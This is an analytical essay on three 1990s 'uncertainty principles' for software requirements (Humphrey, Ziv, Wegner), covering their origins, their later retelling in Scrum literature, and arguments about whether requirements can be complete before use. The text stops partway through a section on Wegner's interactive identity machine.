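# Uncertainty principles for software requirements: Humphrey, Ziv and Wegner

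## What the three principles say and where they come from

Humphrey's requirements uncertainty principle, Ziv's uncertainty principle and Wegner's lemma are statements from the 1990s about what software developers can know or write down before a system goes into use. Writers on software development cite them together to argue that nobody can fully state the requirements of an interactive program in advance. A requirement here is a condition in the world that people want a system to bring about or maintain, such as airline passengers getting the seats they paid for.

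The claim matters because organisations have traditionally bought and built software using the waterfall approach, in which a project settles its requirements first, then designs, codes and tests, and users see the result only at the end. If requirements cannot be complete before the software is used, a waterfall project sets out to build the wrong thing, however well everyone does their job. People in the field have also repeatedly blamed poor requirements for cost overruns, late delivery and disappointed users, as van Lamsweerde notes in *From Worlds to Machines*, an essay on the foundations of requirements engineering. The question of whether requirements can be complete before use now also comes up for general-purpose AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks their developers did not list beforehand, and which work from objectives that somebody has to put into words.

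The three authors were writing about rather different things, though, and only one of them was writing mainly about what users want.

### The original statements

Watts Humphrey (1927–2010) ran development projects at IBM and later worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where he urged programmers to plan, measure and document their work. His principle comes from his 1995 book *A Discipline for Software Engineering*. He wrote that for a new software system, "the requirements will not be completely known until after ..."

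A memorial blog post, *Humphrey's Requirements Uncertainty Principle* (2010), reproduces the sentences around this one, and they slightly change how it reads. Humphrey was discussing design and explaining why most descriptions of requirements are so poor. He added that neither the users nor the designers are incompetent. He said the designer's real job is to find "a workable solution to an ill-defined problem", and he called for a rigorous and explicit design process that would resolve uncertainties about the requirements as early as possible. The passage therefore offers little support for abandoning early analysis.

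Eight years later, Humphrey had moved some way towards building in small steps. In a column of March 2003, reprinted in *The Watts New?* (Humphrey, 2009), he warned programmers that their initial definition of the requirements "will almost certainly be wrong". He advised them to build and test in the smallest practical increments, and to involve users in the early testing. One of his reasons was "a kind of uncertainty principle", by which a new product changes the user's environment and perhaps the job itself.

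In August 1996, Hadar Ziv, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, issued a technical report with Debra Richardson and René Klösch that had "uncertainty principle" in its title. Ziv himself called the principle the Maxim of Uncertainty in Software Engineering. Ziv and Richardson (1997), in *Constructing Bayesian-network models of software testing and maintenance uncertainties*, worded it as "Uncertainty is inherent and inevitable in software development processes and products." Ziv (1997), in *Premises and Hypothesis*, part of the introduction to his dissertation, credited the maxim to the 1996 report and left out the word "development" without changing the meaning.

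Requirements do not appear in that sentence. Ziv did count them among the things developers are unsure about, and Ziv and Richardson quoted Humphrey's principle by name, so two of the three statements already appeared together in 1997. But they wrote more about testing than about requirements. They discussed how far a programmer should trust a module after it passes a given set of tests, when it is safe to stop testing, and whether the test environment resembles the one in which the program will run. These are uncertainties about whether the developers built what they meant to build, and they would remain even if the customer had known and clearly stated every requirement on the first day.

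As a corollary to the maxim, Ziv proposed that developers model their uncertainty explicitly, preferably with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which each link carries probabilities, so that new evidence about one item, such as a failed test, changes the confidence developers should have in the items connected to it. This proposal also had little to do with how often a team should show its work to users. In *Software Uncertainty Modeling*, Ziv (1997) was surprised that few people had tried to model uncertainty when so many had blamed it for late and costly software. In the dissertation he treated the maxim as a premise, which he backed with examples, and set out to test the hypothesis that modelling uncertainty improves developers' judgment. A good result for his networks would therefore support the corollary but add little support for the maxim.

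Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, published his argument in the May 1997 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. He started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which has its whole input on a tape at the start and takes in nothing more while it computes. An airline reservation system, by contrast, keeps receiving messages from travel agents, passengers and other computers as it runs, and its answer to one message may depend on all the earlier ones. Wegner used the term "interaction machine" for a Turing machine extended with input and output while it computes, and he claimed that its behaviour "is not reducible to Turing-machine behavior". The consequence for software engineers, he wrote, is that "complete system behavior for all possible modes of use is unspecifiable".

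Wegner labeled his main statements "Claim" and "Evidence", and he introduced the central one as an informal argument. He called none of them a lemma, which in mathematics means a proved statement used to prove a larger theorem. He did say that a proof could be found by looking to Gödel's work on the limits of formal logic.

Wegner advised practitioners to give up on describing the whole behaviour of a system and to describe its interfaces instead. By interfaces he meant the ways in which particular people use the system, such as a travel agent booking for a client, airline desk staff checking a ticket, or an accountant auditing payments. He wrote that one may specify the *requirements* of a reservation system by the set of all the interfaces it should support. On Wegner's own account, then, the requirements of an interactive system can be stated, even though it is impossible to describe everything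 the system might do across all its uses.

### Sutherland's grouping and the later "laws"

The joint citation seems to go back to Jeff Sutherland, one of the creators of Scrum. Scrum is a way of organising software work in which a team meets daily, delivers working software in "sprints" of 30 days or less, and re-ranks the list of wanted features before each sprint. The three statements appear within a few lines of each other in Sutherland's 2001 article "Agile Can Scale", which he reprinted in *The Scrum Papers* (Sutherland, 2021). He wrote that Scrum supports Humphrey's principle, allows for Ziv's, and accounts for "Wegner's mathematical proof (lemma)" that nobody can completely specify an interactive system. He added that most software is now interactive because it depends on inputs from its environment, which connects Wegner's result to ordinary practice.

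The phrase "Wegner's lemma" appears a little later in the same article, in a sentence that misspells Wegner as "Wagner" and extends the result from specifying a system to testing it. No use of the phrase before 2001 has come to light. Sutherland may not have been the only one to use it that year, since a 2001 book on Scrum by Ken Schwaber and Mike Beedle could also contain it. Either way, the name seems to come from the Scrum literature rather than from Wegner's magazine article.

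Sutherland listed Wegner's demonstration among the "recent publications" that influenced the first Scrum team, at a company called Easel, but the dates are odd. He dated the start of Scrum to 1993 and the sale of Easel to 1995, and Wegner's article appeared in 1997. Perhaps the team knew an earlier version of the idea. It seems at least as likely that Sutherland came across the argument later and found that it suited a method he already had. That would not weaken the argument, but it would make it a justification of Scrum rather than one of its sources.

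Sutherland drew strong conclusions about traditional methods from the three statements. He wrote that these methods assume that developers can specify requirements in advance, that the requirements will not change, and that users know what they want before they see it. He called these assumptions inconsistent with the "mathematical lemmas and principles" he had just cited. He took Wegner's work as mathematical proof that any process that assumes known inputs "was doomed to failure" when building an object-oriented system (one made of components that keep their own data and respond to messages).

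That conclusion takes two steps that Wegner did not take. It moves from the behaviour of a system to the requirements on it, which Wegner kept separate, as his reservation example shows. It also moves from "incomplete" to "doomed", although many incomplete documents do their job and Wegner thought that partial descriptions were a respectable basis for engineering. Sutherland also wrote that 31% of software projects are cancelled before completion, and he gave the flawed assumptions as the cause. The figure does not establish that cause by itself, and projects evidently fail for other reasons too. In the dedication of the same collection, he reports data from the Standish Group, a research firm, showing that 58% of projects using Agile, the family of methods to which Scrum belongs, fail to deliver, although they still do better than traditional projects.

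The statements changed again in later retellings. Al Noel, in Redgate's *Some “Laws” of Software Development*, relays a preface that Sutherland wrote for a later book on Scrum. In this version, Wegner's principle is replaced by Conway's law, the principle that a software system comes to resemble the organisation of the team that builds it. The other two are now called "Ziv's law" and "Humphrey's law".

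In Noel's wording of Ziv's law, software development is unpredictable and specifications and requirements "will never be fully understood". Ziv's maxim concerned uncertainty in processes and products of every kind, test suites included. The law singles out requirements and adds "never". A person could accept the maxim and reject the law without contradiction, by holding that some uncertainty always remains about the code while the requirements of, say, a payroll program do eventually become clear. "Humphrey's law" has undergone a similar hardening: users do not know what they want until they see working software. Humphrey had limited himself to *new* systems, and he had said only that the requirements would not be *completely* known. (Noel was summarising a preface, so some of the drift may be his.)

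The two laws are also hard to reconcile, because Humphrey's "until after" leaves open that using the software will fully reveal the requirements, while the "never" in Ziv's law rules this out. It is therefore safer to quote the 1996 maxim when citing Ziv, and to treat "Ziv's law" as a later claim that needs its own support.

### What can be incomplete about a handbrake

To say exactly what each author denied, it helps to have the vocabulary that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed for requirements engineering in the 1990s. They distinguished the requirement, which is about the world, from the *specification*, which is a description of how the system must behave at its boundary with the world. Between the two stand *domain assumptions*: statements about the world that must be true if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. With $D$ for the domain assumptions, $S$ for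 the specification and $R$ for the requirement, the developers' obligation is to show that

$$D, S \vdash R$$

or in words, that the requirement follows logically from the assumptions and the specification taken together.

Van Lamsweerde explains Jackson's side of this with the example of a car's automatic handbrake, slightly adapted here. The requirement is that the handbrake releases when the driver wants to drive off and stays on while the driver wants to stay put. The controller can't detect what the driver wants. It receives one signal, which reads "up" when the engine speed has risen, and sends one signal, which sets the brake to "off". The specification can therefore mention only those two signals. Suppose it is that the controller sends "off" whenever the engine signal reads "up" and otherwise leaves the brake as it is.

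Whether the releasing half of the requirement follows depends on a series of steps. A driver who wants to leave presses the accelerator, the pedal raises the engine speed, and the sensor reports the rise as "up". By the specification, the controller then sends "off", and that signal physically frees the brake. Every step except the controller's is a domain assumption, and all those assumptions are plausible.

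The other half, that the brake stays on while the driver wants to stay put, also assumes that the engine speed rises at no other time. This assumption is false because, as van Lamsweerde points out, the engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. If a driver waiting on a hill with the engine running turns on the air conditioner, the brake releases, even though the controller has fully met its specification.

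The description of such a system can be complete in two senses. One is *completeness of behaviour*, which means that the specification determines which outputs are acceptable for every possible sequence of inputs. The handbrake controller's specification is complete in this sense because its single rule covers sequences of readings of any length. Without the clause "otherwise leave the brake as it is", it would be incomplete, because it would not define what the controller should do while the engine idles. Wegner's argument is about whether every interactive system can be described by such a rule.

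The other is *completeness of needs*, which means that the stated requirements include everything the people concerned want from the system. Suppose the car maker had written down only that the brake should release when the driver wants to drive off, because nobody thought to mention that a waiting car should stay where it is. The stated requirement now follows from the specification and true assumptions, and the specification is as complete in behaviour as before, but the car still rolls down the hill. Conversely, a car maker may know everything that drivers want from a handbrake and still forget to specify what the controller does when the engine sensor breaks and sends no reading.

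This is why Sutherland's grouping is a little misleading. It makes Humphrey's statement about people's needs seem to have the backing of a mathematical proof. That proof is meant to show that no one can completely describe the behaviour of an interactive system. Whether or not it is sound, it doesn't settle whether users' needs can be known in advance, so Humphrey's claim doesn't depend on it.

### Usually incomplete, or necessarily so

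The principles also have two possible readings. On the *empirical reading*, requirements are in practice usually incomplete before people use the software. On the *in-principle reading*, no amount of skill, time or effort could complete them before then. For a team with an ordinary budget, the practical advice is much the same either way. It differs for someone deciding whether to spend ten times as much on analysis, because on the in-principle reading the extra money can reduce the gaps but not eliminate them.

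The wording of the principles does not always settle which reading was intended. Humphrey's "will not be completely known" could be a forecast from long experience or a statement of impossibility. His remark that nobody is incompetent suggests impossibility, because if competent people always fall short, the obstacle presumably lies elsewhere. But the 2003 column uses "almost certainly", a qualifier that doesn't fit an impossibility. Ziv's "inherent and inevitable" implies necessity, although Ziv and Richardson soften it when they write that removing uncertainties entirely is "generally impossible". Wegner plainly intended the in-principle reading and applied it to behaviour. Sutherland used both readings, opening his article with the supposedly well-known fact that over half the requirements on a typical project change during development, then citing proofs a page or so later.

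The two readings require different evidence. A survey that found late requirements in nine out of ten projects would strongly support the empirical claim, but it would show little about what a better-funded team could have done. A single counterexample should refute the in-principle claim, namely a new system whose original requirements document contained everything its users turned out to want. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because users who make no new requests may simply have stopped asking.

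In the table, "needs" and "behaviour" refer to the two kinds of completeness.

| Author | What the author denies | What the denial concerns | Reading that the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey (1995) | Complete knowledge of what users need from a new system before they have used it | Needs | Either; the 2003 column leans towards the empirical |
| Ziv (1996) | Certainty about the process of development and its products | Neither kind in particular: confidence in requirements, designs, code and tests alike | In-principle, with examples as support |
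| Wegner (1997) | A complete description of what an interactive system does in all its possible uses | Behaviour | In-principle |

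## Arguments from the way software is built and used

Humphrey blamed poor requirements descriptions on the task rather than on incompetent users or designers. *Humphrey's Requirements Uncertainty Principle* quotes him as adding that there is "no procedural way" of solving such an ill-defined problem. He presumably meant that no fixed series of steps leads from users' wishes to the right design.

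This argument supports the empirical reading much better than the in-principle one. Competent people can do a job badly even when it is possible to do it well, for instance because they have too little time or the rules reward the wrong thing. Campbell (2010), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, described such rules in US defence purchasing, where a programme can proceed only after officials have approved its requirements. People under pressure to keep a programme moving settle open questions with arbitrary choices, and the finished document doesn't show which parts were doubtful. Such rules would produce poor requirements documents even if complete ones were possible. To show that requirements are necessarily incomplete, and not just usually so, someone would have to identify an obstacle that more time and better rules would not remove.

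Writers on software have proposed four reasons why requirements are uncertain. People may have needs they have not yet put into words, or the system may change what they need. The world may change for reasons unrelated to the system. The developers may also depend on assumptions that nobody has listed.

### Needs that nobody has put into words

Parnas and Clements (1986) argued in *A Rational Design Process* that users seldom know exactly what they want and cannot articulate everything they do know. Even if users could state all the requirements, developers would discover many details only when they were well into the implementation. Even if developers knew all the details, human beings can master only so much complexity. And even if they could master it all, outside events would change the requirements and overturn earlier decisions.

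Refuting one of these four steps leaves the other three to answer. Only the first concerns whether the stated needs are complete. Undiscovered details and excessive complexity would trouble a team even if its customer had said everything there was to say. The first step is also only a claim that users seldom know exactly what they want, so they may sometimes know. Parnas and Clements, whose paper was subtitled *How and Why to Fake It*, still advised developers to write the documents that an orderly process would have produced, even though no real project is that orderly.

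Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's System/360 project and then the design of its operating system, went further in the same year. In the essay "No Silver Bullet", which he reprinted in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he called it impossible for clients, even with engineers' help, to specify the exact requirements of a modern software product before trying some versions of it. His main reason was that clients hardly ever think about their problem in the detail a specification needs. This describes clients' habits, and a client with a year to think and a good engineer asking questions might do better. Brooks's reason therefore supports only the empirical reading, not his conclusion that exact specification is impossible. His conclusion also leaves open whether clients could specify everything after trying a few early versions.

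Some needs already exist but go unmentioned. A column in Bits&Chips, a technology magazine, points to the gap between what people say they do and what they actually do. Developers get requirements by asking, so the requirements tend to record what people say they do. The columnist concludes that developers should treat software as permanently unfinished. A more modest response would be to watch people work before writing anything down, which would expose a good part of the gap without writing any code.

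Other needs may not exist until somebody asks about them. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, quotes the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, who regarded requirements as emergent, meaning that they do not already exist but arise from interactions between the analyst and the client's organisation. This is an argument in principle against writing requirements without talking to the client. It is a much weaker argument against writing them before the software is used, because analysts and clients can interact for months before anyone runs a program. Goguen himself, with Charlotte Linde, proposed replacing interviews and questionnaires with close analysis of conversation, so he presumably thought better methods could help.

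In a related argument, the discovery happens during programming. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer published a paper on what they called the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation. In the passage Siddiqi quotes, they held that a specification is the part of a multistep development that people have already fixed, and the implementation is the part they have yet to do. In one of their examples, programmers working on a text editor's search command decide to reuse an existing search routine, find that it also accepts wildcards (symbols that stand for any text), and add wildcards to the specification. In another, they store a list in a fixed block of memory, so the specification acquires a maximum list length that nobody had wanted.

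Both examples show a specification changing after it was supposedly finished, but they are weaker evidence about requirements. The memory limit changes what the program does without changing what users need, and a programmer who had chosen the fixed block on the first day could have written the limit down then. The wildcards do look like a newly discovered requirement, but the programmers discovered it before any user had used the editor. Swartout and Balzer therefore gave a good reason to expect specifications to be incomplete before implementation, whereas Humphrey's principle is about what people can know before use.

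### Needs that the system changes

Daniel McCracken, an author of programming textbooks, and Michael Jackson, who later worked with Zave, made the most explicit claim of the period that nobody can fully state requirements in advance, even in principle. McCracken and Jackson (1982), in *Life cycle concept considered harmful*, attacked the practice of running every project through a fixed sequence of phases. They argued that the user does not know the requirements in advance, even in principle, because development changes the user's idea of what is possible, teaches users about their own work, and often changes that work too.

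This is a better argument than the one from silent or thoughtless clients because it applies even to a client who knows and states all its needs. Suppose such a client, a clinic, wants patients to book appointments online so that it gets fewer phone calls. Once booking is easy, some patients reserve three slots and cancel two at the last minute, so the clinic now needs a limit on bookings per patient. The clinic could not have overlooked this need through carelessness, because the need did not exist when it wrote its requirements.

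Still, the argument does not quite establish its conclusion. Let $N_0$ be what the users need before the system arrives, and let $N(S)$ be what they need once they are using system $S$. McCracken and Jackson gave good reasons to think that $N(S)$ usually differs from $N_0$, in which case a perfect record of $N_0$ is the wrong document. But the developers want a system $S^*$ that satisfies $N(S^*)$, the needs that people will have when they use it. Such a system may well exist, and in the clinic's case it is the booking program with a limit built in. If someone on the team had seen what happened at other clinics, they could have asked for the limit from the start. To rule this out, McCracken and Jackson would need the further premise that nobody can predict how a system will change its users' needs without putting it into use. That premise is plausible for a new kind of system but implausible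 for the tenth booking system of its type, which fits rather well with Humphrey's restriction to new systems.

By the same reasoning, putting software into use may not settle its requirements. Campbell observes that a deployed product often changes users' perceptions both of their needs and of what is possible, so that their needs change "yet again". Using the first version shows what people need once they have it. If the developers respond with a second version, those needs may change once more, and nothing guarantees that they will ever stop changing.

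### The comparison with Heisenberg

McCracken and Jackson compared their point to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, arguing that developing a system inevitably changes the environment that created the need for it. Humphrey may have had the same comparison in mind when he named his own principle. *A tale of two uncertainty principles* (2011), a post on a personal blog, notes that he was also a physicist and guesses that he did not choose the name at random. Humphrey's phrase "a kind of uncertainty principle" in the 2003 column makes the guess more plausible without confirming it.

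Heisenberg's principle is a precise inequality:

$$\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge \frac{\hbar}{2}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the spread in the results when physicists measure the position of many identically prepared particles, $\Delta p$ is the corresponding spread for momentum (mass times velocity), and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. If a particle is prepared so that its position is very predictable, its momentum must be less predictable, and vice versa.

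Software writers who cite Heisenberg usually mean the observer effect. *The Software Uncertainty Principle*, a passage from a book on managing software, explains his principle in lay terms as the idea that observing a thing changes it, because the only way to find an electron is to bump into it. Physicists distinguish this effect from Heisenberg's inequality, which follows from the wave nature of matter and would hold even if no measurement disturbed anything. A wave confined to a small region has to combine many different wavelengths, and since wavelength corresponds to momentum, the momentum is spread out.

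Requirements have no such pair of quantities. Learning more about what accountants want does not make a team know less about what travel agents want, and nobody has proposed a minimum number of requirements that every team must miss. The inequality also follows mathematically from a theory that physicists have tested extensively, while McCracken and Jackson's claim rests on experience and argument. What they meant is much closer to the observer effect, as when a survey question gives a respondent a new idea. Even this comparison breaks down in a way that matters in practice, because showing users a program is one of the main ways to find out what they need. Seeing it may change their needs a little, but the developers generally know more afterwards. The comparison with physics is harmless as a figure of speech, but it does not support the requirements principle.

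### A changing world and unlisted assumptions

Parnas and Clements ended their chain of concessions with outside events, and Brooks also stressed that laws, machines and users keep changing around a program. Stack Overflow's *Requirements volatility is the core problem of software engineering* (2020) concludes that a team whose requirements change during the project can satisfy all the original ones and still fail the customer. The article recommends matching the cycle of requirements, development and delivery to the rate at which the requirements change. In a hypothetical project where 2% of the requirements go out of date every month, about 38% of the original list no longer holds if the team delivers after two years ($1 - 0.98^{24} \approx 0.38$), compared with about 6% if it delivers after three months.

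Change that happens independently of the software is a strong argument for short projects but a weak one for any of the principles. If parliament changes a tax rate in June, the payroll requirements that a company wrote in January were complete at the time and became wrong later. Using the payroll program in February would not have revealed the new rate. Independent change can therefore explain why requirements documents and delivered systems disagree, but it doesn't support Humphrey's claim that requirements can't be fully known until the software is used.

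Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, found a deeper problem in the relation between a program and the world. He distinguished S-type programs, which developers can judge purely against a specification, from E-type programs, which people use to carry out some activity in the real world. A routine that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers is S-type. It is correct if it returns that divisor, whatever else is going on. An airline reservation system or a handbrake controller is E-type, and people judge it by whether its effects in the world are satisfactory.

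Lehman set out a Principle of Uncertainty for E-type programs in 1989 and restated it with Juan Ramil in 2002. Such a program operates in a part of the world that has an unlimited number of properties, but the program and its specification are finite. The developers must therefore leave out an unlimited number of properties, and each time they assume, usually without noticing, that the omission doesn't matter. They cannot list or check all these assumptions, and a change in the world can make a true one false. Lehman concluded that nobody can be certain that the next run of an E-type program will have a satisfactory outcome.

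Lehman and Ramil cited a case from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Moon's pull slightly deforms the ground there, changing the circumference of a 27-kilometre accelerator ring by about a millimetre, enough to alter the energy of the particle beam. Someone who wrote software for the ring without considering tides would have implicitly assumed that they made no difference.

In the notation of the previous section, where the developers must show that $D, S \vdash R$, Lehman's principle is about the domain assumptions $D$, and it can apply even when the requirement $R$ is completely known. For example, nobody doubted that the first Ariane 5 rocket should stay on course. But it broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity.

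Of these arguments, only Lehman's clearly supports an in-principle conclusion, since no amount of effort makes a finite list cover an unlimited number of properties. It shows that developers make endless unlisted assumptions, but not that any particular one is false, or that a false one will do harm. The handbrake controller, for example, also assumes that drivers do not weigh three tonnes, which is a safe assumption. The argument also applies to bridges, whose designers cannot list every property of the riverbed, but they can often make up for their ignorance by adding strength. Programmers have fewer ways of doing this, because a number slightly too large for its place in memory can stop a program altogether. Unlisted assumptions may therefore be more dangerous in software, but that would be a difference of degree, and one has to measure it rather than deduce it.

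### Ziv's maxim and his belief networks

Ziv based his maxim partly on human involvement in software. In *Software Uncertainty Modeling* he argued that because humans produce software for other humans, human action, judgement and "inevitably human error" dominate both its development and its use. The outcome is therefore often unpredictable, and uncertainty in natural phenomena adds to this. In *Premises and Hypothesis* he quoted Brooks's view that complexity is an essential property of software, and claimed that uncertainty is inherent to software engineering in the same way.

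The premises are true, but they don't fully support his conclusion that uncertainty is "inherent and inevitable". People make mistakes in all kinds of work, including work whose results are quite dependable because other people check them. Ziv had a better argument about testing. He and Richardson pointed out that only exhaustive testing in an ideal environment would give total confidence, and that this is infeasible for all but trivial systems. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. But this argument is about what developers can learn from tests. The doubts that Ziv and Richardson listed under requirements were different: who the real users are, what exactly they need, and how well the document represents those needs. A diligent analyst can make progress on all of these.

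Ziv and colleagues proposed recording doubts about software as numbers. In their belief networks, each requirement, test suite and piece of code has a value showing how confident the developers are in it. When new evidence arrives about one item, a standard algorithm updates the values throughout the network, following its links in both directions.

Ziv and Richardson tried this on CEquencer, a system that Beckman Instruments was developing to control laboratory equipment for DNA sequencing. The requirements analyst was 97% confident in the requirement for starting and running a "sample table" and 70% confident in the one for starting and running a "method". In interviews with her, they identified seven factors that affected her confidence. Gaps and ambiguities, expected changes, complexity, connections to hardware and reliance on calculated data all lowered it. Good experience with similar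 features raised it, and so did constraints from the laws of nature.

To see how an update works, let $H$ be the hypothesis that the "method" requirement, as written, is what the scientists need. The starting value is the analyst's 70%. Now suppose that a scientist tries an early version and objects to what it does. Assume, purely for illustration, that a scientist would object with probability 0.2 if the requirement were right (some people misread a screen) and 0.8 if it were wrong. Writing $E$ for the objection, Bayes' rule gives

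$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37$$

A single objection lowers the confidence from 70% to 37%. If the scientist had been satisfied, the confidence would have risen to about 90%. The same objection to the "sample table" requirement would have lowered confidence only from 97% to about 89%, because the analyst had better grounds for that requirement to begin with. A manager could use such figures to decide which requirements to show to users first.

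The method revises confidence only in requirements already in the network and leaves out needs that nobody has mentioned, a limitation that bears directly on the principles. The developers could add an item for "our list is complete", but they would have little basis for its starting value. It is also a bit unclear what the analyst's 70% measures, since her seven factors mix doubts about whether a requirement is right with doubts about whether it will be hard to build.

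Ziv tested the remedy with a questionnaire that asked the Beckman developers to trace related items and their confidence levels, with and without the network. They scored significantly better with it, in the statistical sense. In *Dissertation Contributions* (1997), Ziv called the study "confined" and claimed only that such models help developers identify and track changes in confidence. That claim is fair but unsurprising, since the display was designed to show confidence levels. The better scores don't establish that the levels were accurate or that the developers went on to make better decisions. In *Modeling uncertainty in software processes* (1997), Ziv left the more ambitious scheme of updating the values continuously throughout a project for future work.

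Ziv also meant the case study to support the maxim, and Ziv and Richardson reported that CEquencer was full of uncertainties. But a single system can hardly do more than illustrate a claim about all software. CEquencer is even weaker evidence about Humphrey's principle, because Humphrey was writing about new systems and Beckman built CEquencer largely by reusing earlier designs.

### How much more work could remove

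Extra effort affects the four obstacles quite differently. In the table, a prototype is an early working version that real users try, and a simulation is a model of the system and its surroundings that the developers run themselves.

| Source of the gap | More analysis beforehand | A prototype | A simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs not yet put into words | Finds many, especially if analysts watch people work | Finds many of the rest | Finds few unless users take part |
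| Needs that the system changes | Works where similar systems already exist | Shows how individuals react, but rarely what happens when everyone uses the system | Depends on a good model of how people will react |
| Independent change in the world | Covers changes that people can foresee | No help | Tests the design against changes someone has thought of |
| Unlisted assumptions | Finds some, with no way of telling how many remain | Finds those that fail where the prototype runs | Tends to repeat the assumptions of whoever built it |

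The entries on prototypes show that the meaning of the principles depends on whether trying a prototype counts as use. If it does, a team can discover the missing needs before it releases anything, and Humphrey's principle becomes advice to build prototypes. If it doesn't, successful prototypes are evidence against the principle, because they reveal needs that should have stayed hidden until real use. Brooks avoided this problem by including trial versions in his claim. Humphrey's wording leaves the question open, though his advice to involve users in early testing suggests that he would have counted at least some trials as use.

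Prototypes may not be special. Berry and Wing (1984) compared two methods that had produced good software, writing a specification before implementing and building a prototype first. In both, the implementation is the second time the developers think the problem through carefully, and Berry and Wing suggested that this might matter more than anything else about the methods. If they were right, careful thought on paper can uncover some of the requirements that supporters of the principles expect only running software to reveal. This was only a proposal, however, and a written specification probably doesn't reveal users' reactions as well as a working program does.

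Simulation is least effective when the developers' own beliefs are wrong or incomplete. Ziv and Richardson pointed out that tests run in a simulated environment can only be as accurate as the simulation. A developer who never thought of tides will leave them out of the model. Simulation is still useful, as the case of Ariane 5 shows. The official inquiry concluded that tests using the new rocket's expected flight path would have exposed the fault before launch. The engineers already had the relevant facts but had not put them together. Developers can remove any particular unlisted assumption that someone thinks to examine, although they can't remove them all.

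Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, makes the fullest case for diligence. He was arguing against researchers who want systems to revise their own requirements while running because, they say, nobody can anticipate all the requirements beforehand. In his view, engineering any system means building it for anticipated requirements. He accepted that a system's surroundings can change unpredictably, but he thought the only answer was to study the possible contingencies and build for the most reasonable ones, perhaps after weighing costs and benefits.

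He also thought that much apparent uncertainty is vagueness. If a requirement says that staff must order goods "as soon as possible", a customer can't tell whether the system has violated it, and a programmer may read it as two minutes or four hours. The customer can check "within two days of an authorised request", but "within two days in 60% of cases" also needs a period, such as each month, over which to count the cases. A short meeting with the customer would be enough to make these repairs, without anyone having to use the software.

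Chopra and Humphrey disagree less than they seem to, because Chopra's standard of success does not require meeting all of the customer's needs. He asked engineers to choose requirements such that, if there were a contract and the system met them, the customer could not hold the engineer liable. Two parties can agree on such a list before anyone uses the system, so requirements can be complete by this definition. But a customer with no legal complaint may still find that the system lacks something important, which is the disappointment Humphrey had in mind.

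Campbell's position lies between theirs. He held that developers can resolve some uncertainties by analysing the alternatives, while others are inherent in the problem and need different answers at different times or for different customers. For the inherent ones he recommended software product lines, in which a company builds a family of similar products from shared parts. The developers identify in advance where customers' needs may differ or change, and leave those decisions open until late in the production of each product. This works well for changes that people can foresee, but it does not help with needs that nobody has imagined.

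Stopping the analysis early is also risky. While consulting for a company, Berry, Czarnecki and colleagues collected quotations from its staff and explained about 95% of them with a model in which people keep determining basic requirements whether or not managers allow time for it. On this model, a manager who ends the requirements phase early gets a poorer specification, and the remaining questions come up later anyway. The evidence comes from one company, so the model may not hold elsewhere. If it does, it counts against using the uncertainty principles as a reason to skip early analysis.

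Chopra's own design for adaptive systems shows how far diligence can go in dealing with unlisted assumptions. Engineers prepare several pairs of assumptions and specifications, $(D_1, S_1), (D_2, S_2), \dots$, each of which satisfies the same requirement $R$, and a controller switches to the specification that matches current conditions. For the automatic handbrake, one specification could cover driving off with the air conditioner off, and another could set a higher threshold for engine speed when it is on, so that the car would no longer roll down the hill. But if conditions match none of the prepared assumptions, the controller keeps using its current specification. Chopra wrote that a system cannot adapt to a contingency it was not built to handle, which is consistent with Lehman's view.

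## Wegner's mathematical argument that interactive systems are incomplete

Wegner argues that interactive systems are incomplete because they have too many possible histories for the theorems of a logic to cover, even though both collections are infinite.

### Turing machines and interaction machines

A Turing machine has a tape marked off in squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, and it fixes what the head writes, which way the tape moves and which state comes next. In the notation of Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, slightly simplified, a rule has the form

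$$(\text{state}, \text{symbol}) \to (\text{new state}, \text{new symbol}, \text{direction})$$

Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the head is on a stroke, it moves one square to the right without changing it. If the head is on a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. Starting at the left end of three strokes, the head passes over all three and writes a fourth on the blank. The tape is as long as the computation needs, but a computation that stops has used only a finite part of it. Cockshott and Michaelson therefore call the tape unbounded rather than infinite.

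According to Church's thesis, Turing machines can compute anything that a fixed step-by-step procedure can compute. Erkens explains in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction* that extra tapes and similar additions don't increase what Turing machines can compute. Wegner accepted the thesis for algorithms, which take an input and return an answer. He rejected it as an account of everything computers do, because a Turing machine takes no new input while it runs.

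An interaction machine can also receive input and send output while it is running. One of Wegner's examples was a bank account. Its balance depends on all the deposits and withdrawals so far, which the bank can neither predict nor control. Wegner therefore described the behaviour of such a system by its history, the sequence of operations over its lifetime. If the account earns interest, the history must also include the time of each operation. If two people use a joint account from different cash machines, the operations may not have a single order.

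Wegner argued that the messages to an interactive system cannot all be written on a Turing machine's tape in advance, because somebody outside the system can always extend a finite list. If the tape holds ten withdrawals, for example, a bank customer can make an eleventh.

Inputs can also depend on earlier outputs. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* (Goldin and Wegner, 2002) illustrates this with a car that drives itself home from work. The way the car steers affects what its camera sees next, so if engineers replaced the camera with a recording of an earlier trip, the car would usually steer wrongly. A computer that planned every movement of the controls before setting off would need a map of every pothole and a forecast of what each pedestrian would do.

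### A machine that only repeats its input

Wegner's smallest example was the interactive identity machine, which takes in a message, sends the same message out and waits for the next one. If $i_n$ is the $n$th input and $o_n$ the $n$th output, its behaviour is

$$o_n = i_n \qquad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

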